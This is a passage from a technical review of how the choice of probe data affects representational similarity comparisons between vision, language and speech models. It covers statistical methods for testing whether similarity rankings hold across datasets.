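$$\frac{60}{\sqrt{100\times 80}}\approx 0.67$$

Both models could represent everything in their own data and still score only 0.67. If richer captions raised the number of shared features to 90, with 100 features in the images and 110 in the text, the limit would be 0.86. Discarding information can also raise the score. If the first language model dropped the 20 features that images lack, CKA would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, although the model would represent less of its data.

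The limit could also flatten the trend. Language models should become more aligned with vision models as they learn to represent the shared features. Once they represent most of those features, further progress on text-only skills, such as arithmetic, could leave alignment flat or even lower it. That would explain the plateau on reasoning benchmarks, but the plateau could also mean that the models have stopped converging. Comparing the same language models on datasets whose captions share different amounts of information with the images would help distinguish these explanations, because the height of the plateau should rise with the amount of shared information only in the first case.

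## Language models and speech models

The best estimate of how well similarity rankings hold across probe datasets, an average consistency of 0.756, comes from image models. There is less evidence for text and sound models, and much of it concerns how similar models are on average, not whether pairs of models keep the same order from one dataset to another.

### Twenty-three language models on four text datasets

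An early comparison, *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023), used two kinds of text, commonsense questions and coding problems, and 11 models with about 7 billion parameters each. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared 23 open-weight models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used four probe datasets:

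- 1,000 samples from WikiText (Wikipedia articles)
- 1,319 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K
- 1,000 harder mathematics problems from MATH
- 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods

For each text, they took every layer's activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). They then computed linear CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and averaged the results.

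The scores from GSM8K and WikiText agreed relatively little with each other, possibly because Wikipedia articles differ mainly in topic, while arithmetic problems have much the same form and differ in their quantities and steps.

Models from the same family were usually more similar to each other than to other models. The Gemma family had unusually low similarity to the rest, but the lowest WikiText score, 0.106, was between two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Mismatched layers do not fully explain this, because the same pair still scored lowest, at 0.288, when Potter and colleagues matched each layer with its closest counterpart in the other model. They did not test whether a few very large activations dominated the score.

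The 276 pairs include 23 that pair a model with itself, since 23 different models form only 253 pairs. These self-pairs can inflate correlations between datasets. In the version that matches layers, a model always scores 1 with itself. If the other 253 pairs averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two datasets, and their scores on the two were completely unrelated, the correlation over all 276 pairs would still be about 0.68. In the main version, which averages over all layers, a model need not score 1 with itself, but the highest WikiText score (0.92) was also for Phi-4 paired with itself.

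### Similarity and cooperation

Potter and colleagues tested whether similar models cooperate better by having every pair play four games. In the first, one model gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the word. In the second, each decides how much to pay into a shared pot. In the third, each asks for part of a dollar, and neither gets anything if the requests add up to more than a dollar. In the last, each picks a number, trying to match two thirds of the average of the two numbers. The table shows the predicted improvement in the result as similarity rises from 0 to 1.

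| Game | WikiText | GSM8K | MATH | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word guessing | 88.2% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 59.4% |
| shared pot | 34.8% | 32.4% | 33.0% | 29.8% |
| dividing a dollar | 29.9% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 13.7% |
| two thirds of the average | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 3.4% |

All 16 effects were statistically significant. In four creative tasks, such as writing a haiku together, more similar pairs of models produced less varied responses, and this held for every probe dataset.

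Potter and colleagues report no difference in effect size between the probe datasets, although the WikiText estimate for dividing a dollar is about twice the others. They contrast this with Ciernik and colleagues' finding that the link between similarity and performance depends on the dataset. However, Ciernik and colleagues changed the images used to measure both similarity and accuracy, while Potter and colleagues changed only the texts used to measure similarity and kept the games the same.

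The behavioural results also give little evidence about whether the ranking of pairs is stable across datasets. If similarity on each of two datasets correlates at 0.3 with success in a game, the correlation between the two sets of similarity scores could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

### The closest match can change with the documents

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence about rankings. It compares 19 text-embedding models, the kind search systems use to find the passages closest to a query. Its five probe datasets include financial questions, scientific claims and research on COVID-19.

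Averaged over the datasets, linear CKA mostly grouped the models by family. By this measure, three models from different developers (bge-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large) were almost identical, and e5-large-v2 was a close open alternative to a commercial model from Cohere.

Caspari and colleagues then compared the ten passages that each model retrieved for a query. For each pair of models, they divided the number of shared passages by the total number of distinct passages the two retrieved. By this measure, Cohere's model had a different closest match on each of the five datasets. OpenAI's larger model had a more stable closest match, usually SFR-Embedding-Mistral. But the OpenAI model's highest overlap with any other model fell from about 0.6 (seven or eight shared passages out of ten) on one of the smaller datasets to 0.18 (about three out of ten) on the largest.

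Part of that fall is expected simply because the collection is larger, as with image-text pairs. Chance may also explain some of the changes in Cohere's closest match, since each average covers only 25 queries and several models could have been nearly tied.

### Web text can hide the effect of further training

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, measured neighbour overlap with $k=10$ between the layers of 24 language models, using 2,048 web texts. Layers at similar relative depths tended to have similar neighbours, while layers far apart in the same model did not. An average over all pairs of layers, like the one Potter and colleagues used, is therefore harder to interpret, because most pairs compare different depths.

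A superficial feature of the probe data can make two models' nearest neighbours overlap. For one text, about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. These neighbours had little to do with climbing, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. In deeper layers, the two models shared six neighbours, which had no obvious feature in common.

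The choice of text mattered most when Wolfram and Schein compared the original Gemma-2-9B with a version trained further to follow instructions. The two were similar at every depth on web text, but much less similar in the later layers on prompts that test instruction-following. Using only web text would therefore miss much of what the further training changed. The original model's closest match could change if its similarity to other models fell less on the instruction-following prompts, but Wolfram and Schein did not rank the pairs.

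### Which properties of sentences models agree on

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, controlled the text more closely. They used RSA to compare 16 language models on sets of sentences that shared one property.

| What the sentences had in common | Mean RSA |
| --- | --- |
| nothing in particular | 0.48 |
| the task or correct response | 0.52 |
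| meaning | 0.50 |
| context | 0.46 |
| the relation described, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| grammatical form, with different words and meanings | 0.33 |

In another experiment, the models had a mean RSA of 0.31 even on lists of made-up words, which have no meaning or sentence structure. Some of their agreement on ordinary text may therefore come from properties such as spelling and length.

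They also gave one model the original sentences and the other altered ones. Changes such as "nobody is riding the bicycle" to "a person is riding the bicycle" cut RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "the doctor advised the president", made almost no difference. Two models could therefore get a high RSA score on sentences like these even if they represented who did what differently.

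As with image-text alignment, agreement was mostly in the broad layout. On web text, RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 when restricted to close neighbours.

These averages do not show whether the ranking of pairs changed. Wu and Khosla could check this with the same data by correlating the scores for all 120 pairs of the sixteen models on one set of sentences with the scores on another.

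### Speech models on two sets of recordings

*Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020) compared nine speech models, each trained with one of three objectives. Some learned to predict the next stretch of sound, some to fill in hidden stretches, and some to tell the real continuation from other sounds. The probe data came from two standard collections of recorded English, the Wall Street Journal corpus and TIMIT.

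The pattern of similarity looked the same on both collections and with both linear CKA and a second measure. Models with the same objective were always more similar to each other than to models with another objective, even when their architectures differed. All nine models were trained on the same 960 hours of speech, so differences in training data cannot explain this pattern, though they might among the image models that Ciernik and colleagues studied.

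This is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy. Both collections consist largely of people reading English aloud, and Chung and colleagues judged the agreement from heatmaps. Large differences between the three groups would also keep much of the ranking stable even if the order within each group changed.

### Vowels as an outside reference

When two probe datasets give different similarity rankings, there is usually no way to tell which ranking is right, because nobody knows how similar the models really are. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, avoided this problem by comparing speech representations with the acoustic layout of vowels, which they could measure independently.

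A vowel's sound depends largely on two resonances of the vocal tract, called formants. The first tracks the height of the tongue and the second how far back it is. Plotting vowels by these two frequencies gives a map in which similar vowels are close together, and standard signal processing can recover it from a recording without any of the models being tested. The procedure, for each of 15 languages, was as follows:

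1. Find every vowel in the recordings and label its category, using separate alignment software.
2. Measure the two formants of each vowel, convert them to a scale closer to human hearing, and take the median for each category. The distances between categories form the reference table.
3. Average a model's representations of the vowels in each category, and build a table of distances between those averages.
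4. Compute RSA between the model's table and the reference table.

A high score means the model arranges the vowels much as they are arranged acoustically. Khaous and Wisniewski scored 27 representations this way. The table gives the median over languages for each group.

| Representations | Number | Median RSA with the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pre-trained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.900 |
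| spectral features computed without learning | 3 | 0.854 |
| neural audio codecs (learned compression) | 4 | 0.842 |
| raw measurements of four formants | 1 | 0.757 |
| speech networks with random weights | 9 | 0.502 |
| an image model given pictures of the sound, at two frame rates | 2 | 0.330 |

The reference can show that some analyses are wrong, not merely different. For example, suppose simple spectral features capture the layout of five chosen English vowels better than a pre-trained model does, but not the layout of the full set. Then it is wrong to claim that they capture the layout of English vowels better, though the same claim about those five would be correct.

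The reference is also measured, so it can contain errors. Two halves of the recordings gave nearly the same table (median reliability 0.997), but a consistent error in the formant software would appear in both halves and would not lower this figure.

### Which vowels matters more than how many

English had 28 vowel categories, the most in the sample. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of these categories at each of several sizes and measured the gap in score between one pre-trained model, HuBERT-large, and one set of spectral features.

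| Number of vowel categories | Mean gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 (all) | 0.059 | – |

The number of categories had no measurable effect on the average gap, but the choice of categories had a large effect on the measured gap, especially when there were few of them. Two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, while the gap they were trying to measure was only 0.0545. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the spectral features would come out ahead in about 35% of five-vowel subsets, compared with about 10% of twelve-vowel subsets.

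Random subsets may be less sensible than those a phonetician would choose. Restricting the subsets to those about as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced the standard deviation for five-category subsets from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the gap. Four measures of how well a subset covers the vowel map explained only about 10% of the variation, so Khaous and Wisniewski recommend reporting every category.

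The choice of recordings also had an effect. Researchers often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. Polish was the only language in which the spectral features were ahead, and changing the minimum vowel duration between 0 and 100 milliseconds moved their lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

### Why merging categories flatters weak models

Analysts also merge categories that seem too fine to measure reliably. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, every score rose, but the six weakest representations gained 0.123 on average and the six strongest only 0.028. The gap between a strong pre-trained model and random networks with the same architecture shrank from 0.317 to 0.224.

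The likely reason is that merging removes the distinctions that weak models get wrong. Suppose six vowels lie on a line at 0, 1, 4, 6, 12 and 15. A strong model places them all correctly and scores 1, the maximum. A weak model puts the three neighbouring pairs in the right places but swaps the vowels within each pair, and scores 0.83. Merging each pair into one category at its midpoint removes the swaps, so both models score 1.

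### The ranking of models is more stable than the gaps

Khaous and Wisniewski also ranked the representations on each subset of English vowels and correlated the rankings. The second column of figures leaves out the random networks and the image model.

| Rankings compared | All 27 | The other 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two draws of 20 vowels | 0.969 | 0.921 |
| two draws of 14 vowels | 0.926 | 0.838 |
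| two draws of 5 vowels | 0.539 | 0.313 |
| RSA and Procrustes distance, on the same vowels | 0.872 | 0.635 |

With 14 or more vowels, the choice of vowels changed the ranking less than switching from RSA to Procrustes distance did, but with five it changed the ranking much more. The correlations are higher with all 27 representations because random networks and an image model are easy to tell from speech models on almost any set of vowels.

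The difference between the results for 14 vowels and five comes partly from the test's design. Two random draws of 14 from 28 have seven vowels in common on average, while two draws of five have about one. Five vowels also give only ten distances to put in order, compared with 91 for 14 vowels. Splitting the 28 vowels into two halves would be a stricter test of whether the ranking holds for different vowels. The Spanish recordings have only five vowel categories, so any ranking of models on Spanish rests on ten distances.

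Rankings of languages were less stable than rankings of models. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked the 15 languages by the gap between a pre-trained model and spectral features, and the rankings with and without the 100-millisecond minimum correlated at 0.507. The corresponding rankings of eight representations correlated at 0.922.

### Closeness to a reference is not similarity between models

The results on choosing and merging vowels come from English alone, because no other language in the sample has enough categories to explore so many subsets. Khaous and Wisniewski did not repeat these tests on images or text, so the effects may differ in size there. Merging matters only when researchers average inputs into categories. Most of the comparisons of image and language models described so far treat each image or text separately, so the relevant choice for them is which inputs to include.

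A more basic limit is that the study ranks models by their closeness to the vowel map, not pairs of models by their similarity. The first ranking only partly constrains the second. If two models each have an RSA of 0.9 with the vowel map on the same vowels, their RSA with each other can be anywhere from $0.9^2-(1-0.9^2)=0.62$ to 1. If they each score 0.5, the lower limit is −0.5. The order of the models could therefore stay the same on every set of vowels while the order of the pairs changed.

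## Choosing probe data and reporting the result

How to test a similarity ranking depends on how broad the claim is. Suppose a team compares 20 models on 1,000 street photographs and finds that one pair of models is more similar than another. The team might claim that this holds for those 1,000 photographs, for street photographs from the same source, or for images in general.

The first claim needs no statistics, because the same models give the same scores on the same photographs. The team can test the second claim by resampling its photographs, but it needs other kinds of images to test the third.

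Resampling one dataset cannot support the third claim because it does not measure how the gap between two pairs varies from dataset to dataset. Suppose pair 1 scores 0.05 higher than pair 2 on average over many datasets, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.06 between datasets. On the street photographs the gap is also 0.05, with a sampling error of 0.005, so almost every resample puts pair 1 ahead. But if the gaps are normally distributed, pair 2 is ahead on about one dataset in five. Using a million street photographs would reduce the sampling error to about 0.0002, but pair 2 would still be ahead on about one dataset in five.

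### Resampling the inputs

For the second claim, the team can bootstrap the gap between the two pairs. It draws 1,000 of its photographs with repeats allowed, scores both pairs on that sample, and subtracts one score from the other. It repeats this at least 1,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the differences.

Both pairs need the same draw, because a draw with many easy images may raise both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared part of that increase. If several images come from the same patient or video, the draw should take whole patients or videos, because images within them are not independent.

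Repeated photographs in a draw distort some measures. When a photograph appears twice, the copies are each other's nearest neighbours in every model. Each photograph in a draw has one extra copy on average, so with $k=10$ about one neighbour in ten matches automatically, and a true overlap of 0.09 is measured as about 0.18. For RSA, dropping the comparisons between copies is enough. For neighbour overlap, drawing smaller subsets without repeats and rescaling the spread to the full sample size is simpler.

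### Leaving out one model at a time

If the claim is about vision models in general, the models are a sample too. Each model belongs to many pairs, so the unit to remove is a model with all its pairs. For $N$ models, drop each in turn and recompute the correlation between two datasets' scores. Call the result without model $i$ $r_{(i)}$, and the average of these results $\bar r$. The *jackknife* standard error is

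$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{(i)}-\bar r\right)^2}$$

If removing each of 64 models in turn gives 64 results with a standard deviation of 0.005, the standard error is about 0.04. The standard error is much larger than the standard deviation because removing a single model changes the result little.

The separate results also show whether a single model is responsible for the correlation. Here is an invented example with four models:

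| Model pair | Score on dataset 1 | Score on dataset 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A and C | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| B and C | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| A and D | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| B and D | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| C and D | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The correlation over all six pairs is above 0.99, but only because D is unlike the others on both datasets. The correlation over the pairs that exclude D is −1.

Models from the same family can make even this test too easy. Mahner and colleagues ranked 162 vision models by universality, or how widely each model's dimensions recur in the others. The ranking correlated at 0.97 with the original when they recomputed the scores from random samples of 32 models, but at 0.83 when they excluded whole model families. Excluding families is the harder test because a random sample usually keeps some relatives of the models it omits.

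Resampling inputs and models together needs a correction. Part of the error comes from particular combinations, such as one model handling one photograph oddly, and resampling both at once counts that part about three times. For an average over a simple table of inputs by models, the corrected variance is

$$V=2\,(V_{\text{inputs}}+V_{\text{models}})-V_{\text{both}}$$

where the terms on the right are the variances from resampling inputs alone, models alone and both. For example, if inputs contribute 1 unit of variance, models 4 and combinations 1, the three variances are 2, 5 and 8. The formula gives the correct total of 6. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* deals with the same problem for stimuli and experimental subjects.

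### Treating datasets as a sample

A claim about other kinds of data needs several datasets, and its precision is limited more by the number of datasets than by the number of images. Ciernik and colleagues calculated 253 correlations with a standard deviation of 0.124. If these were independent, the standard error of their mean would be 0.008. But they come from only 23 datasets, and if most of the variation comes from individual datasets, the standard error could be as high as 0.037. Recalculating the mean with each dataset left out in turn would show where in that range the standard error lies.

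The spread of the individual correlations matters more to someone with a new dataset. The range within two standard deviations of the mean of 0.756 is about 0.51 to 1, the maximum.

These figures assume the 23 datasets resemble a random sample of the datasets the claim covers, but nobody drew them at random. A stricter check is to leave out a whole category, such as specialist images, and measure how well the ranking on the remaining datasets predicts the ranking on that category.

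Noise in the scores can also lower a correlation between datasets. To measure it, split each dataset's images in half, score the model pairs on both halves, and correlate the two lists. After adjusting for the smaller samples, this gives reliabilities $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$, and the correlation without noise is approximately

$$\frac{r(A,B)}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

If the observed correlation is 0.756 and the reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.82. The remaining gap between 0.82 and 1 reflects differences between the datasets, and adding more images from the same sources would not remove them.

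### Stimuli chosen to make models disagree

Random inputs may not distinguish models well. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) tested how well six networks predict people's judgements of how different two faces look. The networks had the same architecture but different training. Some learned to identify people, some to reconstruct images, one to classify objects, and one to recover the settings of the 3D face model that generated an image (*inverse rendering*). On random synthetic faces seen from the front, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted these judgements.

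The researchers therefore also built *controversial* stimuli, which are inputs chosen so that the candidate models make different predictions. They trained several copies of each network from different random starting weights. For a set of faces $\xi$, one copy of network $m$ supplies simulated judgements $\tilde y^m$, and a second copy supplies predictions $\hat y^m$. In simplified form, the usefulness of the set for identifying $m$ is

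$$u(\xi,m)=f\Big[\psi(\tilde y^m,\hat y^m)-\max_{m'\neq m}\psi(\tilde y^m,\hat y^{m'})\Big],\qquad f(x)=-e^{-10x}$$

$\psi$ is the correlation between two lists of face distances, so the bracket is the margin by which the correlation for network $m$'s own copy exceeds that for the best rival. The function $f$ penalises confusions heavily, with a penalty of 2.72 for a margin of −0.1, 0.14 for a margin of 0.2, and 0.02 for 0.4. Guo and colleagues averaged $u$ over all networks and layers, then adjusted the faces step by step to raise that average, with limits to keep them looking like faces.

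They checked the sets in a simulation. A third copy of each network generated judgements from each of its 16 layers, with 1,000 random draws at each level of added noise. A set succeeded if the best match among the six candidates was the network that had generated the judgements, so the chance rate was one in six. Controversial sets succeeded more often than random ones for all three kinds of face. For the human experiment, the researchers kept 12 of every 36 candidate sets, partly on the basis of this success rate, so the chosen sets probably identify models better than a typical optimised set.

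In that experiment, 864 people judged the faces. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs of networks differed significantly.

| Kind of face | Random sets | Controversial sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| synthetic, seen from the front | 0 | 9 |
| synthetic, varied pose | 7 | 14 |
| photorealistic | 12 | 11 |

Optimising the faces helped a lot with synthetic faces but not with photorealistic ones, which already varied enough to separate most of the networks. The counts may be too high for conclusions about new sets of faces, because the statistical model did not let the gap between two networks vary from set to set. Versions of the model that did were numerically unstable.

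A controversial set cannot estimate how similar models typically are, because it is designed to lower their agreement. It can also change their order. Guo and colleagues report that the order was largely the same on random and controversial sets. But on random photorealistic faces, the inverse-rendering network predicted people's judgements significantly better than the network trained to identify synthetic people (a difference of 0.104 in Fisher-transformed correlation), and on controversial ones it did significantly worse (−0.088). It is therefore best to report results on a random set from the same source as well.

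The same method could help decide whether model B or model C is closer to model A. Researchers would look for images on which B and C give different distances, then check whether A's distances are closer to B's or C's. The answer would still depend on the kind of image. In the face study, the inverse rendering network was among the best on synthetic faces, while the network trained to identify people from real photographs was best overall on photorealistic ones.

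### Scores for single inputs

When two model pairs swap places in the ranking, it helps to know which inputs are responsible. Suppose two pairs have equal scores on 900 photographs, but pair 1 scores 0.20 higher on the other 100, all taken at night. Pair 1 then leads by 0.02 on average, entirely because of the night photographs. This breakdown works for neighbour overlap, which is an average over inputs, but it does not work directly for linear CKA, because linear CKA is not such an average.

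The pointwise score from Kolling and colleagues gives every input a value, but that value depends on which other inputs are in the probe dataset. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, tried to remove this dependence by rotating all the models into a common space:

1. Take every model's representations of a set of alignment images, and add zeros to the shorter ones so that all have the same length.
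2. Average the models' representations to make a template.
3. Rotate each model's representations to fit the template as closely as possible, and average them again. Repeat until the template stops changing.
4. Apply the final rotations to new images. An image's score is the average cosine similarity between its rotated representations, over all pairs of models.

They learned the rotations from 45,000 ImageNet images and scored 5,000 others. Typical, unambiguous images scored high, while cluttered or unusual ones scored low. A probe dataset with more typical images could therefore have a higher average similarity even if the scores for each type of image stayed the same.

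The choice of models made little difference to which images scored highly. Scores correlated strongly between convolutional networks and transformers, and between supervised and self-supervised models. Networks with random weights gave largely unrelated scores. For language models, the agreement between groups was weaker and more variable.

The choice of alignment images mattered much more. When Saha and colleagues learned the rotations from bird images alone, the scores for new bird images were close to those from the full set of categories. When they left birds out, the scores for bird images were largely uncorrelated with the originals. The same happened with animals. A score from this method is independent of the other test images, but the score still depends on whether the alignment images cover that kind of input. Rotations learned from everyday photographs may therefore give misleading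 scores for tissue slides.

Mahner and colleagues looked for the image properties, or dimensions, that models agree on, using 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object. Differences between kinds of object made up about 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions, while differences between photographs of the same kind made up about 71% in the least universal tenth. The less universal dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity table as the universal ones. Using a probe dataset with only one kind of object should therefore remove much of what the models agree on and leave much of what they disagree on.

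### What to report

A comparison of models should report:

- Every dataset, and the rule for including inputs. For vowels, Khaous and Wisniewski found that the minimum duration could nearly erase a gap between two representations. How much the rule changed the mix of vowels did not predict its effect on the comparison (correlation 0.118 over 15 languages), so researchers need to try several rules.
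- Scores for each dataset separately. Averaged over all the faces, the inverse-rendering network and the network trained to identify people from real photographs differed by only 0.006. On random sets, the first led by 0.100 on synthetic faces with varied pose, and the second by 0.173 on photorealistic faces.
- Correlations between rankings, with intervals and the number of models. The correlation of 0.922 that Khaous and Wisniewski found between rankings of eight speech representations has an interval from 0.59 to 1.00. With only three models, a Spearman correlation between rankings of pairs can take just four values: −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.
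- The layer, and how the researchers chose it. Picking each model's best layer favours models with many layers. In a test on simple generated shapes, ResNet-50 recovered the known layout better than raw pixels did when Khaous and Wisniewski used its best layer (0.731 against 0.693). When they compared all models at the same relative depth, raw pixels beat ResNet-50 (0.605), CLIP and DINOv2.
- The similarity measure and its settings. These can matter as much as the choice of images, as they did for the medical models. For vowels, changing how RSA measures distance left the ranking of models mostly intact (0.929) but not the ranking of languages by their scores (0.432).
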